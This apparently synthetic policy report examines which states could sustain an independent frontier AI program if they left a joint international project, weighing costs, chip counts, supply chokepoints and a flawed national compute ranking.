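# Which states could build frontier AI on their own

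## What counts as an independent frontier AI program

A frontier AI program is a developer's continuing effort to produce one leading AI model after another, together with the chips, data centres, staff and experiments it requires. Private companies run these programs today, and most of the strongest models are built in the United States and China (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Some researchers have proposed that states jointly fund and govern such a program. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a global project of this kind as one way for states to relax a treaty that restricts AI development. It also warns that the project would need a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination and, if it succeeded, could become powerful relative to any single member.

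Suppose one member of such a project asks for, say, a larger share of the computing time or a veto over what the project releases, and threatens to leave and build its own models if refused. If it really could build them alone, the other members may lose its money and engineers by refusing, and face a competitor outside the agreed rules. If it couldn't, they would be conceding to a threat it couldn't carry out, and other members may try the same thing. They therefore need to estimate what the member could do alone before they answer. The member needs that estimate too, because a state that overrates itself can leave and end up with neither the project's models nor its own.

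### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or close to the highest capability reached so far. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as examples. Models keep improving, so last year's frontier model is usually no longer one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced systems of the day.

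Lawmakers need a definition they can measure, so *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later training by the developer. As chips improve, developers well behind the leaders will cross that fixed threshold. The legislature foresaw this and told a state agency to reconsider the definition every year, starting by January 2027. For judging an exit from a joint project, a definition relative to other developers' models is better, because the departing member will bear the consequences of any gap between its models and everyone else's.

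Compute is the computing power used to train and test AI models and to run them for users. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the on-paper processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips to this unit by dividing their peak rate of low-precision arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or the share of peak speed that engineers achieve in practice.

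A frontier AI program involves much more than a training run, as OpenAI's use of compute shows. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), up from 103,000 two years earlier. Roughly half of its 2025 compute went to research and training, and the rest to serving about a billion users. Epoch AI had earlier found that most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A government that budgeted for only one large training run would therefore fund a fraction of what OpenAI does.

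AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor. The most widely used generation in early 2026 was HBM3e. *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026) names Samsung and SK hynix, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron as the three leading makers. All three have been converting production lines from ordinary memory to HBM. SK hynix ranked first in early 2026, according to TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis*. A stage with so few suppliers is a chokepoint, where one supplier or its government could stop everyone further down the chain.

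Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. One example is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that developers cannot take back an open-weight release. The largest of these models still need a lot of compute and expertise to run.

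The remaining two terms come from bargaining. A member's outside option is the best result it can get if it leaves the project or never joins. For a state with no developer of its own, that might be a subscription to a foreign company's model. An exit threat is credible only if leaving would serve the member better than staying. A member that threatens to leave is bluffing if it would lose the project's models and gain nothing comparable. Building alone is only one possible outside option, so a member that cannot build alone may still have a credible exit threat.

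### Three grades of independence

People disagree over which states could have "sovereign AI" partly because they use the term for very different things. In the first and strictest grade, a state owns every stage of the supply chain, from chip design to the finished model. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) defines AI sovereignty this way and calls it unrealistic for any state other than the United States and China, leaving open whether those two could achieve it. Chatham House, the London policy institute, holds that full self-sufficiency is impossible even for them.

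Present evidence supports Chatham House's view that no state owns the whole AI supply chain, since even the United States, China, Taiwan and South Korea each lack part of it. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips. American developers therefore rely on factories abroad, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are Korean. China is spending heavily to produce its own chips, but Song and colleagues judge that it still lacks the scale and technical maturity of the supply chains aligned with the United States. The chips that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies include products that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export controls (rules that require a government licence before a product goes to foreigners). Taiwan and South Korea hold stages that everybody else needs, but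 Schwab and colleagues find no frontier developer in either.

A state can meet the second, less demanding grade while importing a great deal, provided it could keep producing models for several years after foreign suppliers stopped delivering. It might do this with the chips already in its data centres, weaker domestic chips made in large numbers, stockpiled memory, or a mixture. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) similarly describes sovereignty as the ability to design, operate and control AI systems "without excessive reliance on external actors", but does not specify how much reliance is excessive. Counting the years a program would last after a cut-off makes "excessive" measurable.

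At the third grade, a state has a national developer that depends on imported inputs, which another state can withhold. The developer may be good and its models widely used. Späth calls the sensible version of this "managed dependency", in which a government picks its foreign suppliers, spreads its orders among them and bargains over terms. In a less sensible version, the government buys "sovereignty as a service". Song and colleagues describe technology firms that market local clouds and bundles of hardware this way, though these products only look autonomous and deepen the buyer's dependence.

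In the rest of this report, a solo program is one that meets the second grade, meaning it could survive a cut-off. Requiring a state to own the whole chain would rule out every state, including the United States, yet no negotiator would dismiss an American threat to build alone just because the chips come from Taiwan. Accepting any national developer would be too lenient, because it would include a state whose program depends on the goodwill of governments it has just broken with.

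Such goodwill can end quickly. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The company could not separate its foreign users from its domestic ones in time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski, who recount the episode, add that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and that their contracts gave them no remedy. Stopping chip deliveries works differently from cutting off models, but the episode is good evidence that a government will act at short notice and that being an ally offers limited protection.

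### Three levels of ambition

How long a state could hold out depends on what it is trying to build. The most demanding aim is frontier parity, which means building models as capable as anyone's, generation after generation. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. A developer that had matched OpenAI at the end of 2023 and then received no more chips would have had about a seventeenth of OpenAI's compute two years later. If compute grows at anything like that pace, a stockpile does not preserve parity for long, and the state needs a supply of new chips that keeps growing after the cut-off.

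A fast follower stays a fairly steady number of months behind the frontier. Späth finds that open models have repeatedly closed the gap within months. But a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American governments tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and hacking is only one skill, so the gap may be narrower elsewhere.

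Followers may also struggle to keep up on their own, because some of their catching up may depend on distillation, in which developers train a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. Späth expects followers' ability to stay close behind to depend on how well the leading firms protect their models from cheap replication. A state that left a joint project and lost access to its models would have to make more of the advances itself, and could fall further behind.

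The least ambitious training goal is to build one model that roughly matches the frontier of twelve months earlier. If open models trail the frontier by only months, a state can often download something as good. But most open-weight releases come without the training data or the training pipeline, as Tse and colleagues note, so a state that only downloads learns less about making the next model. It also depends on others continuing to publish. Rebuilding one model is still not enough to count as a program. Running a downloaded model on domestic chips is a more modest goal, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider that kind of control achievable for states with little AI capability of their own.

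A solo program can aim for parity with the frontier or for fast following, and parity costs far more. Any assessment of a state's prospects has to specify which goal is meant, because the same stock of chips might sustain a follower for years but be far too small for parity.

### Two hard cases

*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cautions that judging by where data is located can overstate a state's control, which also depends on who owns the machines and who supplies them. The paper reports a census of public cloud chips that places countries with enough infrastructure to develop AI in a "Compute North", those equipped mostly for running models in a "Compute South", and the rest in a "Compute Desert". A state could be placed in the North because it hosts enormous data centres that foreign companies own.

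The United Arab Emirates is close to this case. Its partnership with the United States gives it access to American frontier compute, and in return, according to Song and colleagues, it accepts export controls and limits on working with China. A host government could seize the data centers, but it would then have one generation of chips with no assured source of the next, and it would still need a laboratory able to use them. Hosting alone is not a solo program at either level of ambition, though a very large seized stock might keep a follower going for a while.

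A state belongs in the third grade if it has an excellent laboratory that rents its chips from foreign companies, because a foreign government could cut off access. If a laboratory outside the United States rents from Microsoft, Amazon or Google, for example, Washington could order the company to end the contract, and the laboratory would keep its staff and code but lose its means of training. OpenAI and Anthropic also own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies such as these, Epoch AI reports, but this does not expose the United States to a foreign government because the companies are American. Chinese developers have some exposure, since Epoch AI notes that they can obtain cloud compute offshore, but most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China.

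Both cases depend on which government can give a binding order to whoever controls the chips. Statistics on ownership and location each provide only part of that information.

### What a middle power is

Most states that might make an exit threat are neither the United States nor China, and the more powerful of them are usually called middle powers. For AI, Chatham House defines middle powers as countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence the technology. If the question is which states could compete, this definition assumes the answer.

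In a paper published in August 2026, Schwab and colleagues give a checkable definition of an AI middle power. It is a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer, but whose market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. "No frontier developer" means that, according to published outside estimates, no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model at or above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. They treat France and Canada as boundary cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models but fall below the threshold on estimated compute.

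Either country could cross that line with one larger training run and be no better able to survive a cut-off. The definition therefore describes where a state stands today and leaves open what it could do, which is an advantage here. However, the sample of twenty is wide and includes Kenya and Nigeria because of the rules they are drafting, which matter for regulation but very little for building models. Below, a middle power is a state with real economic or technical weight that hosts no frontier developer.

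### The tests in order

1. What would a program cost each year, at parity and as a fast follower?
2. How many chips do the state's own companies and agencies control, and how many more could they make or buy?
3. Which foreign firms or governments could stop the supply of chips, memory or chipmaking equipment, and for how many years would the program carry on without them?
4. Does the state have the electricity, the money and the researchers to use the chips it would still have?
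5. If it fails alone, could it pass together with other states in the same position?
6. Whether or not it can build, would leaving serve it better than the terms on offer inside the project?

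## Working out what a program costs

The price of training one model is the easiest cost to calculate, and it makes a frontier program look much cheaper than it is. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimate uses the peak speed of the H800, a variant of the H100 chip for the Chinese market, which is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. The assumptions are that developers achieve 15 to 35% of this peak in the main phase of training and pay $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% and $2, a run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs roughly $225 million. The largest known run, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI,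 which comes to $1.1 billion on the same assumptions, an amount many governments could afford.

### What the price of one run leaves out

OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows that a developer has to pay for much more than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated from press reports of the company's financial documents that it spent $5 billion on compute for research and training that year, and another $1.8 billion on serving customers. The biggest final run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed occupied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The low ends of its assumptions give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. Its central estimate for the final runs of all the models OpenAI released in the period was around $500 million, a tenth of the spending on research and training compute. These figures are uncertain because OpenAI showed the documents to investors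 in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and because Epoch AI had to guess over how many years the company was spreading some of its research costs.

The other nine-tenths went on experiments at various scales, on generating artificial training data and on models that were never released. Some of it was wasted, since chips sit idle while engineers debug a failed job or wait for the next one.

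To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research compute bills when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of the bill at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, without which it falls to about 12%. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ greatly in size and business model, and the final run was a minority of the cost in each.

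The final training run is also a bad guide to whether costs are rising. OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2025, but someone looking only at the final runs would have concluded that the company was getting cheaper to match.

A newer cost is the AI agents that work inside the laboratory, mostly writing and running code. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. This is still a small part of the total. At $2,000 a day each, a thousand researchers would use $500 million of agent time in a year, while OpenAI's research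 and training compute for 2026 probably costs around $25 billion (half of the $50 billion it plans to spend on compute, if last year's split holds). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a set of projections accompanying a scenario about rapid AI progress, likewise allocates only 5 to 10% of a leading company's compute to running research agents, and 35% to experiments. But according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, agent spending by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling roughly every month, and a few more months of that would make agents a major expense.

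### How much compute the leaders use

Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026. They cover everything each developer used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving models, whether it owned the chips or rented them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
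| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is the firmest in one respect, because the company has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the conversion from capacity to compute, which relies on Nvidia's specifications and a guess at OpenAI's mix of chips. A second method, which divides OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill by plausible rental prices, gives a broadly similar answer. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between uses. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses many of its chips to choose advertisements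 and posts.

OpenAI is the only developer with a usable estimate of how its compute was used. Half went to research and training, or about 870,000 H100-equivalents if the 2025 split still applied at the end of that year. A state that wanted to match OpenAI's research without serving its customers would aim for that figure rather than OpenAI's total.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet made up 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but because installation takes time, probably only 12 to 16 million were running. All five developers together probably used less than half of those.

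Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, is the best yardstick for physical scale. Epoch AI projected that it would reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second in November, with 946 megawatts available to its computing equipment, behind the 1,037 megawatts at New Carlisle, the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Colossus 2 is still the largest by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 was equal to about 1.6 sites the size of Colossus 2.

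### The $500 billion estimate

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that it would cost a coalition of middle powers about $500 billion over four years to build a complete program from nothing, seeking parity with American developers. Leicht made the estimate in June 2026, days after the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models.

| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 GW | 275–300 |
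| Rented and requisitioned compute until those are ready | 25 |
| Electricity (3) and grid and power plants (10) | 13 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI firms | 25 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Domestic political support | 80 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The items add up to his total, but he says that he is no expert on chips or data centres, that his numbers "might be off by a lot", and that he trusts only the order of magnitude. The question is therefore which errors would be big enough to matter.

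Leicht's staff budget contains a small error. He wants about 150 senior researchers at $5 to 8 million a year each, which comes to between $3 billion and $4.8 billion over four years. He writes $10 billion, which would mean nearly $17 million a year each. Correcting this lowers the program's total cost by about 1%. The larger staff item is $40 billion for some 3,000 engineers, an average of $3.3 million a year each. He sets pay this high because the project would have no shares to offer, so it would have to match in cash what American firms pay in stock. If half that pay were enough, the project would save $20 billion. The rest of the staff budget is $2.5 billion for about seven founders and at least $10 billion to compensate recruits for the shares they leave behind.

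Leicht's $3 billion estimate for electricity looks too low. Data centres drawing 5.5 GW around the clock would use about 48 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 96 in total over the four years if the capacity came online evenly. The estimate therefore implies a price of about 3 cents a kilowatt-hour. At 8 cents, a less optimistic price for industrial power, the electricity would cost $7.7 billion. This error is also small compared with $500 billion, though finding enough power may be harder than paying for it.

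The $3 billion for foreign agents is about $2,400 per working day for each member of staff. That is four times what OpenAI's median researcher was using in August, so the allowance was generous when Leicht made it. If spending per researcher doubled every month, it would reach the allowance in two months, and at the level reached after four, the same 18 months would cost about $12 billion. Leicht also doubts that American companies would sell their best agents to a competitor, and if they refused, the money would not help.

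Anthropic pays SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month to rent Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. On the same terms, Leicht's $25 billion for temporary compute would pay for 20 months. Colossus 1 alone has about a third of the compute OpenAI was using for research and training at the end of 2025, so the project would start with a substantial amount.

The estimate for political support is the least certain of all. It covers subsidised electricity, payments to regions that host data centres, and compensation for people who lose out, which Leicht calls "effectively a package of bribes". A government with a secure majority, or one that doesn't face elections, might spend far less. A state that already has a strong developer could also skip most of the $25 billion for acquisitions, which Leicht wants for the teams and data of firms such as Mistral and Cohere.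 Without political support and acquisitions, the total is $381 to 406 billion, which is closer to what a single state would have to pay for the technical work.

Leicht's estimate leaves out some costs. He expects governments to keep subsidising the developer after its first frontier model, because it would have few customers, but he doesn't say by how much. He also doesn't estimate the cost of replacement chips after year four.

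The number of chips matters more than any of this, because chips and data centres make up nearly three-fifths of the total. The unit price seems fair. Installing 3 million chips for $275 to 300 billion works out to $92,000 to $100,000 per chip. A Blackwell chip has roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, depending on the version, so 3 million of them are worth about 7 to 7.5 million H100-equivalents, at around $40,000 each. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each.

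Leicht's figure of 7 million H100-equivalents is four times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, or six to seven sites like Colossus 2. It assumes that the project needs about as much compute as one major American developer has already scheduled, with less for customers and more for research. But 7 million may not be enough by the time the four-year build finishes in 2030. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of that year, as much as Leicht's finished project. Because the project would spend hardly any compute on customers, it is fairer to compare it with the half of OpenAI's compute that goes to research. If OpenAI's fleet kept quadrupling every year, that half would pass 7 million H100-equivalents around the middle of 2027.

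So Leicht's total is probably too low for parity at the end of the four years, unless the leaders slow down. It is a better estimate of the cost of getting close to the frontier within about two years, when he hopes the project could deploy its first frontier model. Spread evenly over the four years, the total comes to $125 billion a year. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, though it rents its chips and so pays for them over several years, while Leicht's coalition would buy them outright.

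### What it costs to follow

Fast following has cost much less. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures exclude salaries, and Z.ai's also excludes the cost of hardware it owns.

That spending produced a respectable model. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, matching the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Hacking is one skill among many, and Z.ai has surely raised its spending since the period covered by its prospectus. But even ten times the disclosed figure would be about $2 billion, a sum many middle powers could afford every year.

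The cost of following rises with the leader's spending. If MiniMax and Z.ai were typical, a follower needs to spend 3 to 4% of what the leader spends on research compute. OpenAI will probably spend $25 billion on research compute in 2026, so following it would cost $0.7 to 1.1 billion. That cost would triple if OpenAI tripled its spending again. A state with a fixed cash budget would gradually fall further behind.

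It is less certain that a state that had left a joint project could follow this cheaply, since it might no longer be able to distil the leaders' models. In theory, followers save money because the leaders have already found out which ideas work. Denain and Wu tested this by reasoning that a follower should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and according to Anthropic it also ran a large distillation campaign that collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu regard the question as open.

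Leicht argues that a state shouldn't mount a large national project just to build a follower. If the United States withholds its best models, followers can no longer copy or even observe them, and their own weaker agents will leave them further behind each year. If it doesn't, a state can import the models and save its money. The first point is a good reason to doubt that the Chinese figures would apply to a state on bad terms with Washington. But there are also cases in between. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the American order came on 12 June 2026 and that foreigners had the more widely used of the two models back on 1 July. A domestic model six months behind would have been valuable during those weeks. Leicht himself grants that followers weaken American leverage and give secure access where the very best model isn't necessary, and he would have governments encourage them if ordinary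 economic policy is enough to do it.

### How fast an old capability gets cheaper

The least ambitious goal was to match the year-old frontier once. A state using a training run the size of Grok 4's would pay about $1.1 billion for that final run, plus the cost of any unavoidable experiments. If it needed as many experiments as OpenAI did in 2024, the total would be around $11 billion. It would pay much less if it could copy a known recipe, and better methods developed since then should also make the final run smaller.

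Waiting brings the price down further, but estimates of how fast vary widely. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level and the test. After a year, a workload that cost $1 million would cost about $111,000 at the slowest rate and about $1,100 at the fastest. Chips explain little of this, since they have become only about 30% more cost-effective per year. Most of the fall must come from better models and software, and perhaps from sellers accepting thinner margins.

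There are good reasons to plan on the slow end of the estimate, or on an even slower fall. A small model can match an older, larger model's score on one test and remain worse at most other work, which makes the fall in price look steeper than it is. The estimate also covers only the price of running a model. A laboratory building one has to pay for experiments and staff as well, and salaries don't fall at that rate.

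The cost of the best available performance can rise at the same time. Agents that take on longer tasks generate far more text per task, so a model's most impressive work may cost more even as each word gets cheaper. Cottier and Rahman (2024) also found, in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, that the training costs of the largest models were growing at that rate. Falling prices therefore help a state match last year's abilities but do very little to help it reach parity.

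### Matching the leader three years late

Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the change isn't statistically significant, and buyers may just be waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Individual developers and sites have grown faster. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, twice what OpenAI had in all its data centres at the end of 2025. The compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

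The leaders can't outgrow the rest of the industry forever. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Within five years they have about 80%, and after that they can grow only as fast as chip factories do. A newcomer that builds from 2026 to 2030 might therefore see the leaders slow down halfway through. It would also be trying to buy chips while the two richest customers were buying most of the supply.

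Suppose a state sets out to match OpenAI as it was at the end of 2025, and succeeds at the end of 2028. It would need 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $70 billion today at $40,000 each. If the cost-effectiveness of chips and data centres improves by 30% a year, the price falls to about $32 billion by 2028. That is a large national project, but several middle powers could pay for it.

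If OpenAI's compute grows only as fast as the world's new capacity has been growing, 2.5 times a year, it will by then have about 27 million H100-equivalents, and the state will have 6% of that. If OpenAI's compute keeps quadrupling every year, it will have about 112 million, and the state will have less than 2% of that. The state's models would still be better than OpenAI's were in 2025, because its researchers could use three more years of published methods. But the state would probably be a follower, and a model as good as its own might already be available to download.

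Matching all of OpenAI's compute in 2028 instead, at 2028 prices, would cost the state about $500 billion in the slower case and $2 trillion in the faster one. Without the half that serves customers, it would cost $250 billion or $1 trillion. Leicht's $275 to 300 billion for chips and data centres would cover the $250 billion, provided the state waited to spend most of it on 2028 chips.

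## Counting the chips each country has and can get

A state with Leicht's budget would still need to obtain 3 million advanced chips, minus any it already had. Published figures for how many chips each country has vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things.

### Why the national shares differ

The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records. It reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Trade records can trace most advanced AI chips from Taiwan, because nearly all of them go through packaging plants there (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*).

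The American share is rising. It was 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's annual figures. China received 18% of the chips by number, but its chips were weaker on average.

Epoch AI has also counted chips in two other ways, and the results for China range from 5% to 15%.

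| What Epoch AI counted | United States | China | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute supplied to each country, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | Who owns or uses the chips; shipments missing from trade records |
| Known clusters by location, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | Clusters that researchers have not found |
| Chips by the owner's nationality, end of 2025 | at least 71% | just over 5% | Smuggled chips, compute rented abroad, unsold stock |

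Customs records are unreliable when the exporting and importing countries report different amounts for the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, treats the gap as a possible sign of smuggling. A count based on Malaysian records alone would include those chips in Malaysia's total.

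The cluster figures depend on which sites researchers can identify. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, warns that the Chinese numbers are lower bounds because China reveals little about its computing infrastructure. That doesn't mean China's 15% share is too low, because researchers missed clusters in other countries too. The 15% figure is also the oldest of the three, and the United States has since taken an unusually large part of the new supply.

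The ownership figure for China is the lowest, mostly because it omits smuggled chips. It gives China just over 5% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, or a little more than 1 million. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding those brings China's total to about 1.7 million, or 8% of the world total, which is close to the customs figure.

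*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, separately estimated a similar total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. By its estimate, rentals make up more than a third of that, which leaves at most 1.9 million inside China. The total is meant to be accurate only to within an order of magnitude, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, 8 to 10% seems the best estimate of China's share of the world's chips, and 5% is too low for judging what China could use.

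Later totals are much higher because Chinese companies have kept buying, building and renting chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, including about 1 million in foreign clouds.

According to the customs figures, all other countries together received about 18% of the compute. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, that would be 3.6 million, or about twice what OpenAI alone was using. In the cluster data, the rest of the world has only about 10%, and Epoch AI describes the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal. These three countries have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, but their governments and universities have bought far fewer AI chips than the American technology companies.

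### Location, ownership and control

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly five times as many as all Chinese companies combined legally owned. Google's own TPU chips made up nearly 4 million of these. Other American owners, such as SpaceXAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, bring the national total above 71%.

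Some of those chips are abroad. Most American chip exports go to data centres that American firms build in other countries, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security. So companies from countries other than the United States and China own considerably less than the 18% located outside those two countries.

A country's chip count depends on whether chips are assigned by location, use or ownership. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their compute abroad. Epoch AI tracks several sites outside China whose tenants are probably Chinese, and three data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor hold 94% of the compute at those sites. The Johor chips count as Malaysian by location and mostly Chinese by use, while by ownership they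 belong to whichever company bought them.

These answers don't settle whether Malaysia or China could keep using the chips if the United States objected. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled the deal in early November after American officials expressed concern. The United States didn't need to seize the chips because Oracle, an American company, owned them.

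A government can rely on a chip over the supplier's objections if the chip is on its territory, the chip's operators must obey that government, and the chip will keep working without foreign software support or spare parts. A rough count therefore starts with the chips that are in the country and owned by its own companies or agencies.

For the United States, this is most of the world's stock. For China, it is probably most of the 1.7 million estimated above, because even smuggled American chips keep working without their maker's approval, though they become harder to repair and replace. For a middle power, it is whatever its own firms have bought, which is part of the 18%, but nobody has measured that part well. As explained earlier, a middle power can't rely on foreign-owned chips on its soil or on chips its companies rent abroad.

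### The ranking that puts the United Arab Emirates second

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the American data-centre company TRG Datacenters, gives very different figures. It credits the United Arab Emirates with 23.1 million H100-equivalents, second only to the United States with 39.7 million, and places China seventh with 400,000. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, repeats the figures and presents the top ten's total of 79 million as compute that these countries "collectively operate".

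The Emirati figure cannot be right because it exceeds the world's entire stock, which Epoch AI put at just over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. TRG's numbers are also inconsistent with each other. It says the Emirates have about 188,000 AI chips, so each would have to match 123 H100s, but a Blackwell chip matches about 2.5 at most.

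TRG took its data from Epoch AI's list of clusters, which includes sites that companies have only announced. Two of these, both in Abu Dhabi, make up 22.5 million of the 23.1 million H100-equivalents TRG counts for the Emirates. One is a 5-gigawatt campus planned for 2030, which Epoch AI rates at 20 million and labels "a very rough estimate". The other is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI planned for 2029 and rated at 2.5 million. Stargate UAE is part of the 5-gigawatt campus, so TRG counted it twice. Without the two entries, the Emirates have at most 600,000, and some of those may be planned too.

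The rest of the table has the same error. A single planned site accounts for all of South Korea's 5.1 million, and announced projects make up nearly all of the totals for Saudi Arabia, France and India. The American total seems to include a rumoured Meta campus, rated at 20 million, that Epoch AI marks as unlikely. China probably ranks so low because it announces so little. The Federal Reserve left China out of its own chart of planned clusters for that reason.

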